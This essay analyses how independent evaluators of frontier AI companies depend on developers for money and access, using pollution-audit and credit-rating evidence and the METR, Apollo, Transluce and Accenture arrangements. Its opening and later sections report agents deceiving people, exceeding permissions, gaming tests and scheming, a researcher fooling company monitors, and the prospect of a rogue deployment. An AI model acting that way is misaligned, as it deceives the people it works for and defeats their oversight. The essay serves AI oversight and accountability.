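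METR organised its evidence like a criminal investigation, into means, motive and opportunity:

- **Means.** Agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth.
- **Motive.** Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.
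- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. METR's researcher at Anthropic disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. Monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately, however, if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have kept it running if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this to change within months. Testing a single finished model could not have supported that conclusion, because it depends on the companies' monitoring as well as on the models. METR considers periodic assessments of whole companies much more promising for this risk than the usual test at release.

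METR has since published its own list of questions it thinks developers should help answer: what internal incidents reveal about models' aims, whether internal agents could do serious harm unnoticed, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed the last question at one company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

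The four companies kept some control over the earlier exercise too. Any of them could have withdrawn before approving the use of its confidential information, and the public might never have known it took part. They could not veto the report, but METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which a customer or regulator might have found the most useful result. It also left out some unflattering claims that it did not consider solidly defensible or particularly relevant. METR attributes several of these choices to its need for good working relationships with the developers. It accepts no payment for this work, so fees do not explain the choices.

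## Dependence on a client's money

A developer that pays an evaluator can stop paying it. An evaluator is financially independent of a developer if nothing it might report would change how much money it can expect from that developer.

By this definition, an evaluator can take a fee and remain independent. A retired engineer who does one job for a fixed sum, and wants no more work, has nothing to gain from pleasing the client. An evaluator that hopes for a contract next year has a reason to please the developer, even if the developer has never paid it. So does an evaluator that owns shares in the developer, because a damaging report could lower their value.

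OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on the result stops the company from withholding a fee because the findings are bad, but the company can still hire a different evaluator next time. In October 2026, Anthropic described a broader test, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

Evaluators can be honest without being independent, since plenty of people bring bad news to those who pay them. But readers of a report can rarely tell how honest the evaluator was. They can at least ask who paid and what share of the evaluator's income the payment made up.

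### The argument against the client-pays model

In the client-pays model, the organisation under assessment chooses and pays its assessor. The usual argument against it has four premises:

1. The client chooses the assessor.
2. The client can tell a lenient assessor from a strict one.
3. The client gives more work to the lenient one.
4. The assessor's fear for its reputation does not outweigh that reward.

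If all four are true, assessors that want to stay in business will gradually become more lenient, even if nobody bribes or threatens them.

Developers choose most of their outside evaluators today, and new laws may leave that choice with them. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that under the leading American proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs), developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed IVO, which would also report to federal overseers. Licensing would limit developers to approved firms, but they could still pick the most lenient one. LawAI would rather require developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurers judging the danger have their own capital at stake.

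A developer can probably also tell which evaluators are strict, because the field is small, several evaluators publish their reports, and the developer's own staff understand the tests. A new evaluator's strictness is harder to judge before the first contract.

It is much less certain that developers reward leniency. A company that wants to find the holes in its safeguards before criminals do should drop a red team that finds nothing. Leniency becomes valuable when outsiders will see the result or when something depends on it. In spring 2026, Connecticut passed a law that sets up a pilot with up to five approved independent verification organizations, whose certification would help a company in court. A developer might sensibly hire a tough red team for private use and a more lenient firm for the certificate.

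Evaluators have a reason to protect their reputation by being strict, because a developer gains little from the approval of an evaluator that nobody believes. Some developers may therefore pay extra for a strict evaluator. But leniency hurts an evaluator's reputation only if somebody exposes it, and outsiders can rarely repeat a test of an unreleased model.

### How the client's share of revenue matters

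Buyer concentration affects how much an evaluator loses when a client leaves. Suppose that an adverse report carries a 20% chance of losing the client it concerns. A lenient report carries a 5% chance of exposure, which would cost the evaluator 60% of its revenue. (These figures are invented.) Leniency then costs 5% × 60% = 3% of expected revenue. The cost of honesty depends on the client's share:

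expected cost of honesty = chance of losing the client × client's share of revenue

| Equal clients | Each client's share | Cost of honesty | Cost of leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 3% |
| 4 | 25% | 5% | 3% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 3.3% | 3% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 2.9% | 3% |
| 20 | 5% | 1% | 3% |

For an evaluator with two clients, honesty costs more than three times as much as leniency, but with twenty clients it costs a third as much as leniency. The two costs are equal when the client supplies 15% of the evaluator's revenue (3% / 20%).

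An evaluator that does only frontier work can't spread its revenue over twenty clients, because there aren't that many buyers. If the six companies that signed the White House accord were the only buyers, at least one would have to supply at least a sixth of the firm's revenue, which is just above the 15% line. That line applies only to this example, but any small market limits how far a specialist can diversify.

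A seller's dependence on a client does not always follow from how concentrated the market is. A large consultancy can sell to a market with very few buyers without needing their money, while a firm with a single client depends on that client even if there are hundreds of other buyers it has not managed to win.

An evaluation firm has an incentive to be more lenient with the developers that pay it most, which probably also have the most powerful models. If four developers supply 70, 15, 10 and 5% of a firm's revenue, and an adverse report loses it on average a fifth of the revenue from the developer concerned, then a report on the largest client loses the firm 14% of its total revenue and a report on the smallest loses it 1%.

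An evaluator depends less on each client when evaluators are scarce. If other developers were waiting to hire the firm with two clients, so that it could quickly replace four-fifths of the lost revenue, honesty would cost it 2% instead of 10%. Donations also reduce this dependence. If donors supplied 80% of the revenue and the two clients 10% each, honesty would again cost 2%.

Two other changes to the example show why having many clients may not be enough. If the chance of exposure were only 0.5%, leniency would cost 0.3% of revenue, and the firm would need about 67 equal clients before honesty became cheaper. If instead other clients heard about an adverse report, and each had a 5% chance of leaving for a more lenient firm, honesty would cost a firm with twenty clients 1% of revenue for the client concerned and 4.75% for the other nineteen. The total of 5.75% is well above the 3% cost of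 leniency, and adding more clients would never bring it below 5%.

### The Gujarat pollution audits

Something like this seems to have happened in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its High Court has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and the plants discussed here each hire and pay a private audit firm. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

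The old system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time). This was less than the estimated cost of collecting and analysing the samples, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

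The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
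- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges' staff repeat the measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules, and found that the auditors had been hiding many violations. The auditors had reported that only 7% of the plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors had also reported 73% of the plants as just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, when only 19% were in that range. A reading there counts as compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

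Under the old rules, auditors reported about 85% of readings across all pollutants as compliant, but 56% were compliant in the repeat measurements. The new rules cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5.

Nine firms worked under both the old and new rules in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest firms. It also did not make auditing much more profitable, because proper measurement added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs and the average fee rose by only 21,000.

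Some psychologists have argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot be impartial even if they try. Duflo and colleagues treat their experiment in Gujarat as a test of whether this bias persists when auditors' incentives change, and it mostly did not.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also emitting less pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

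The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show whether paying auditors from a central fund would have worked alone. The researchers doubt that it would. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work, and without the repeat measurements a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, because reported pollution jumped in the treated plants just as the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so another change at the same time might explain the jump.

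The experiment also did not test buyer concentration. In the first year, 42 audit firms submitted about 340 audits, or eight each on average, to hundreds of customers. The client-pays model failed even though demand was not concentrated, so splitting demand among more buyers would not have fixed it.

### Credit ratings and company audits

Research on finance addresses more directly whether bigger clients get gentler treatment. Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

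Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that while only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bonds higher ratings than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's. The increase came in bonds that were expected to bring larger fees or had lower credit quality, where S&P had the most to gain from a generous rating.

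Pressure can also act within a single organisation. Griffin and Tang (2011), whose work Duflo and colleagues also summarise, studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors in slices. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these obligations more accurately than the team closer to the business did, and the gap in accuracy predicted later downgrades.

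The evidence on company auditors is more mixed. In *Does Size Matter?* (2001), Reynolds and Francis examined the local offices of the five largest accounting firms, because a client that brings in little of a global firm's income can still be important to one office. They found no sign that offices favoured their large clients. If anything, auditors treated them more conservatively, which Reynolds and Francis attributed to concern for reputation.

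Studies of the consulting fees that companies pay their auditors have had mixed results. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies paying their auditors relatively more for non-audit services showed more signs of adjusting their accounts to look better. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between these fees and auditors' warnings that a company might not survive. The two results are compatible, since an auditor might allow some flattering accounting but still warn of a likely bankruptcy.

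None of the company-audit studies assigned clients or fees at random. Auditors may turn down large clients whose accounts look risky, which would hide any leniency towards the large clients they keep. The null results are still evidence against the view that dependence on a client always produces lenient reports.

Legal liability may help explain why auditors did better than rating agencies. American investors can sue an auditor over false accounts, while the agencies long argued that their ratings were opinions protected as free speech. Journalists and short sellers also examine large companies' accounts, so an auditor has more reason to expect false accounts to be exposed.

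### How far this evidence applies to AI

Frontier AI evaluation most resembles these industries in that clients choose and pay their assessors. Gujarat and the bond market both show that the same assessors can report differently when the payment arrangement changes. AI evaluators are probably susceptible to this too, even if they care about safety.

Differences in how easily others can check the work matter more than differences in motive. The Gujarat engineers could take another sample from the same chimney. A second AI evaluator could rerun a hacking test on the same version of a model, if the developer allowed it. But there is no single correct reading to compare with a judgement that a company's overall risk is low, so evaluators can't be paid a bonus for accuracy. Bond ratings are at least tested eventually, because some of the bonds default. If an evaluator wrongly calls a model safe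 and no harm follows, nobody may ever discover the mistake.

The stakes for the client also differ. In the year before the experiment, the Gujarat regulator cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants in the study that submitted audits, so plants had a reason to pay for a false report. American AI developers have mostly volunteered for evaluation, and no official can block a release because of a bad result, so leniency should be less valuable to them now than it was to a textile factory. The danger of lenient evaluations will grow if certificates start to give developers legal protection or permission to release a model.

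Fear of lawsuits is probably weaker among AI evaluators than among company auditors. Someone who relies on a system card usually has no contract with the evaluator, and would struggle to prove that a more lenient test caused a loss. The accounting studies are also a poor guide to extreme dependence on a client, because large accounting firms have thousands of clients and a small evaluator might have two.

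### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in a partnership that is an unusually open example of a client paying its assessor. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, though it said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources and that neither exists yet. That is a fair description of the options for an evaluation on this scale, but Anthropic remains the paying client in the meantime.

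Accenture looks very safe when judged by the share of its revenue that comes from one client. Even if all of Anthropic's $200 million a year went to Accenture, which is unlikely, it would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. With the invented probabilities used earlier, an honest adverse report would reduce Accenture's expected revenue by 0.06%.

The figure for the whole company may understate how much the people who do the work depend on the client. Reynolds and Francis studied local offices for this reason. Faculty, an Accenture business, leads the work. If Anthropic supplies a large part of Faculty's income, its managers have jobs and budgets to protect, even if the loss would be too small for Accenture's shareholders to notice. Neither company has published the share of Faculty's income that comes from Anthropic.

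Accenture's $1 billion could make it less dependent on Anthropic, since an evaluator that pays for its own staff and tools needs less from its client. But Accenture can recover the money only by selling evaluations, and if the skills are useful mainly inside frontier developers, it will need Anthropic or one of very few others as a customer. The investment would tie Accenture less closely to Anthropic if Faculty could use the same staff to test AI systems for banks and governments.

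The companies' other business together is a bigger worry than the evaluation fee. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a partnership that included:

- a dedicated Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff
- Claude Code for tens of thousands of Accenture's developers
- a joint product to help companies adopt Claude Code and measure its value
- joint services for banks, healthcare and government, and a jointly funded centre inside Accenture to design more of them.

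Accenture is therefore a customer of Anthropic, a partner in selling its products, and its evaluator. Being a large customer gives Accenture some leverage, since Anthropic would not want to lose its business. But Accenture also sells services built on Claude, and its consultants would find those services harder to sell to a hospital or a bank if its evaluators reported that Claude was dangerous. This would be true even if a government paid the whole evaluation fee.

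Accenture had announced a similar deal with OpenAI a week earlier, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025). Having both partners makes Accenture less reliant on either, and a client discouraged from using Claude might buy OpenAI's models through Accenture instead. But a finding that made businesses wary of AI in general would hurt Accenture whichever developer it concerned.

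Accenture probably passes Anthropic's own October test for financial dependence if one counts the whole company. Operational dependence is harder to judge, because tens of thousands of Accenture's developers have access to Claude Code but could presumably switch to a competitor's tool. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform the evaluations, but the commercial work that provides this knowledge also creates the conflict of interest.

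There is no public evidence that Accenture has softened a finding, but the arrangement is too new to have a track record. The research on consulting fees does not settle what to expect. Adverse findings in Accenture's published reports would offer some reassurance, as would the same conclusions from a second evaluator with no stake in selling Claude.

### METR

METR refuses payment from AI companies. Its *Why donate?* states that it also turns down donations made by employees of frontier companies or at their direction. This probably excludes many of the people who have both an interest in AI safety and money to give.

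Developers don't pay METR a fee, so they can't withdraw one if they dislike its findings. METR partly disagreed with Anthropic about its August risk report, and the two organisations still work together. This is weak evidence against the idea that developers drop any evaluator who contradicts them, because it is only one case and Anthropic would have attracted bad publicity by ending the relationship.

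Evaluators can also become dependent on donors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a commentary on nonprofit funding, uses a financial filing by Redwood Research to argue that a nonprofit relying on a few large grants can lose most of its revenue from one year to the next. If one donor supplied half of METR's income and had a 20% chance of leaving over an unwelcome report, publishing that report would reduce METR's expected income by 10%.

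The pressure would probably push the other way, however, because a donor who worries about catastrophic AI risk is more likely to be disappointed by reassuring results. METR has still published some, including its agreement that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. METR also lists many varied donors, including the Audacious Project, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. The list doesn't give each donor's share, so readers can't tell from it how much funding METR would lose if its largest donor left.

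Relying on donations may also limit how much of this work the field can do. METR's $71 million in commitments over six months was a lot for a nonprofit, but Anthropic's planned investment is larger. If every trustworthy evaluator refused developers' money, donors and governments would have to pay to check some of the world's richest companies, or less checking would get done.

METR's free use of the companies' models is still a financial benefit, which makes METR slightly dependent on the companies. If paying for that use cost $3 million a year (an invented figure), METR could raise the money from donors, so a developer's threat to end free use would not worry it much. But donors could not replace a developer's permission to test its unreleased models or read its internal records.

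## Dependence on a developer's access and permission to publish

METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it needs Anthropic's permission to see the company's unreleased models and internal records. Relying on a developer's permission in this way is access dependence. An evaluator is free of it if its future access doesn't depend on what it reports.

An evaluator can depend on a developer for money, access, both or neither. A consultant whom a developer pays to test its public chatbot depends on the developer for income, but could use the chatbot through an ordinary account. METR depends on Anthropic for access but not for income. It needed nobody's permission to test the downloadable DeepSeek and Qwen models, and lists those tests as having "no company involvement".

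Permission to publish is separate from access. A developer may open its records to an evaluator but forbid it to publish what it finds, or may let an evaluator publish everything about a model it has had little access to.

### Why an unpaid evaluator might soften a report

An evaluator that depends on a developer for money is tempted to please the developer in order to stay in business. Depending on a developer for access can create the same temptation even for an evaluator that cares only about informing the public, because it needs access to future models to keep reporting on them.

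Suppose such an evaluator expects to write one report a year about the same developer for five years, and has bad news every time. A candid report is worth 10 to the public and a softened one 6. Each candid report carries a 20% chance that the developer will end the evaluator's access for good, while a softened one carries no risk. (All these figures are invented.) Being candid every year then has an expected value of

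10 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴) = 33.6

| Plan | Expected value to the public |
|---|---|
| Candid every year | 33.6 |
| Softened this year, candid afterwards | 35.5 |
| Softened every year | 30 |

Softening the first report gives a better result than constant candour because it protects the four reports that follow. But a year later, softening the next report also comes out ahead, by 30.4 to 29.5 over the remaining four years. An evaluator that always expected another five years of access would keep postponing candour, and the public would get the worst of the three results.

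The temptation disappears if the risk that the developer will retaliate is below about 12%, because candour is then the better choice from the start. An evaluator can therefore report honestly without a guarantee of access, but it needs good reason to think that one harsh report won't end the relationship.

This dependence is worse because evaluators have few developers to turn to. If an evaluator works inside two companies and loses access to one, it becomes more dependent on the other, its only remaining way to see inside a frontier developer.

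### From approval to redaction

According to contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, evaluators could use their work in research papers only after submitting it to OpenAI and getting written approval. OpenAI's confidential information included the output of any unreleased model and anything an evaluator created or discovered by using one, so evaluators had to keep their own findings about such a model confidential until OpenAI released it or agreed to disclosure.

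OpenAI said its review was meant to protect confidential information and check accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and Irregular all published reports after it. But the published wording does not limit the grounds on which OpenAI can refuse permission to publish.

The cuts could be minor in practice. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was missing from METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None of these omissions affected METR's conclusions.

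The agreements of autumn 2026 mostly replace the developer's right to approve the whole report with a right to redact particular passages. The evaluator can then publish its verdict even if the developer dislikes it. How much this helps readers depends on what the developer may remove and whether the evaluator may tell them about the removals.

### METR and the other evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic has given six METR employees what it calls employee-like access. They have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more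 limited rights to publish.

Anthropic describes the arrangement as a substitute for full disclosure. Some of the evidence about its models could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to see this material and give the public "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

In METR's November assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was still free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing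 the information they removed.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is partly commercial and partly about safety, since a rival that learned how to automate its research would also speed up the AI race. It is plausible, but only people who have seen the redacted evidence can judge whether it justifies every redaction.

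Anthropic still allowed embarrassing criticism from METR to appear in public, along with some of the private wording behind it. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speed-up just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought an overall speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

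Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, gives the best argument for publishing evidence as well as verdicts. If evaluators explain what they saw and how they analysed it, outside scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and a developer will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra also wants companies to learn from each other's safety work, which they now do mainly through public documents. This aim conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting, because details that help a competitor copy a safety practice may also help it build more capable models. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

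### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own subject and terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out common protocols, under which the assessors publish independently but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developer. Its team will look for signs that training rewards such behaviour, that tests can provoke it, or that it has already happened during internal use. The team will also examine whether a model's written reasoning would reveal the behaviour. The first stage includes access to selected unreleased models, checkpoints and training data, and to researchers who can explain them.

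Apollo Research plans two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns by talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo calls these rights to describe its own constraints "meta-transparency" and regards them as an essential part of the agreement.

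Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception and manipulation. It will get a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

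The most restrictive term in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. If Transluce finds that a released model behaves well and an internal one deceives its users, the public will hear only about the released model. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside OpenAI's management will see them. Transluce can also take disputes over access and redactions to the committee.

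METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. In the first, it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. METR may choose its own priorities, searches and experiments within that run, but it may not choose a different run. The two sides have reached a preliminary agreement on the second assessment, in which METR would again try to get past OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents.

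Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. It will use its own software to monitor and debug training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish findings as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values being a separate company, but OpenAI's interest in buying it makes Goodfire an awkward choice of independent assessor.

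The three best-documented agreements differ most in how long they last and what the evaluator may publish:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, under a pledge of ongoing access | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Whether models try to subvert control | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
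| What the developer may hold back | Sensitive information (in the November assessment, any non-public information) | Confidential information, and unattested statements by staff | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may say about its limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | Which questions it could not assess, and how redactions and refusals affected its conclusions | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

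### How the terms compare with the evaluators' own demands

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 sets five minimum conditions that can be used to judge these agreements. They concern independence, a range of viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and staff of several evaluators.

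Both companies do well on the second condition because each has brought in several organisations with different expertise. On independence, METR and Transluce take no payment from their hosts, but Accenture sells services built on Claude, so it fails the Forum's test of having no other significant business with the developer.

The transparency terms only partly match what the AI Evaluator Forum wants. The Forum would allow redaction only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI's right to request the removal of "other non-public information" from Transluce's report is broader than the Forum would allow, as was Anthropic's right in METR's November assessment. Transluce can, however, contact an oversight body directly, as the Forum wants.

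OpenAI's terms fall furthest short on access. The Forum asks for the same access as a developer's own "highly privileged employees", including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity two months earlier. An evaluator that wants better terms may still accept worse ones because the alternative is no access. Transluce may also have judged that a modest pilot was the quickest way to a better agreement, since it and OpenAI intend to follow up with broader and deeper access in early 2027.

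The condition on retaliation bears most directly on dependence on access. The letter mentions protection from lawsuits and loss of funding, but not from loss of access, which an unpaid evaluator has more reason to fear. Transluce's summary of its terms mentions no protection against retaliation, though the full agreement may contain some. One remedy would be a fixed term of access that the developer could not cut short because of an unfavourable finding.

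GovAI's design recommendations go further than the Forum's on timing and on what happens after a report. Besides continuous assessment, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls for detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer would have a narrow right to redact, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions mattered. A named senior employee would be responsible for the developer's response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board. The developer would also publish a plan for acting on the recommendations.

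Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to the continuous work the paper prefers than OpenAI's pilots of six weeks and four months are. A team doing a short assessment may find a flaw but leave before the developer has tried to repair it. However, evaluators who stay for years may come to identify with the developer, and the paper's recommendations do not remove that risk.

The same paper mentions exit clauses as a way to reassure nervous developers by letting them withdraw before the findings are published. Such a clause amounts to a veto unless the evaluator may announce the withdrawal. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR accepted an exit clause under which it could not announce a withdrawal.

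### The argument over OpenAI's pledge

In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Critics argue that the November agreements do not provide this access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

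The rules on conversations matter because employees know where the weak points are. In Von Arx's words, "They tell you what you're missing." Apollo may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore can't use Apollo to raise a concern without management's knowledge.

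OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request a company statement about anything they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

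Both sides can be right, because deep access to a few systems is different from an employee's general access. But the critics have the better case on whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise, and Transluce's description of its access supports them. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. But Altman had promised more than the accord called for, and Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI's failure to mention that promise means it is retreating from it. He still welcomes the pilots, because nobody forced OpenAI to hold them and the partners are credible.

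### Why a developer might limit access

Giving evaluators employee-like access increases the trade-secret and legal risks that already make developers hesitate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that visiting evaluators may overhear conversations and that a court can demand their records. In a voluntary system, developers can avoid these risks by refusing access, so very demanding terms could leave evaluators with fewer developers willing to host them.

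Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Even within METR, only researchers working directly on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename, according to *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026).

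OpenAI's rules have precedents in older industries. European Central Bank inspectors work to a scope set beforehand. The International Atomic Energy Agency needs a state's consent for each inspector it sends to that state's nuclear facilities, partly to protect industrial secrets. OpenAI's approval of each Transluce employee is therefore less unusual than it may look. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised.

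These precedents support controlling what information leaves the building more clearly than they support keeping evaluators away from staff and messages. An evaluator who works on a company laptop in a company office, and must have any notes checked before taking them home, can safely see more than one who connects from outside. GovAI's researchers suggest that an evaluator under strong restrictions might pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor. Slack is a harder case because a search for messages about one safety test could also turn up customers' data or details of a colleague's medical leave. OpenAI could reduce that problem by opening only the channels relevant to an assessment.

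A delay before publication has a similar justification. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. Computer security researchers often wait in the same way before describing an exploitable flaw. The argument for delay is much weaker when the developer can't quickly fix the problem, as with evidence that training has made a model deceptive. A long delay could then keep the public from learning of the problem while the company continues to use the model.

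Amodei also used bank supervision as a comparison when he pledged to embed evaluators. But a bank can't send its examiners home because it dislikes their conclusions, and the AI agreements lack that protection. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that calling METR a meaningful check is therefore misleading. He is right about the authority, but an evaluator without legal power can still hurt a developer by publishing, and Anthropic would attract news coverage if it ended METR's access after promising it so publicly.

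### Whether criticism has cost an evaluator its access

In the best-documented cases, evaluators published unwelcome findings and then got more access. Apollo Research reported in December 2024 that several frontier models were capable of scheming when strongly pushed towards a goal. Its *Scheming research* lists an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and the embedded pilot followed in November.

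METR complained in April 2025 of having relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and reported that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its favour, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI rejected suggestions that it was compromising on safety. METR nevertheless tested GPT-5 with OpenAI's cooperation four months later.

The pattern continued in 2026. In March, METR announced that one of its staff had found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic let in a team of six in October. METR also investigated the Hugging Face incident, and its president gave the Senate written testimony about it in September. METR published its findings on weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October, less than four weeks before OpenAI announced the embedded agreement.

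None of these episodes ended with a developer shutting the evaluator out, but they are too few to rule out a substantial risk. If each critical report carried a 20% chance of losing access, evaluators would still keep access through four reports 41% of the time (0.8⁴). It would take 14 such reports without a loss of access to bring that figure below 5%.

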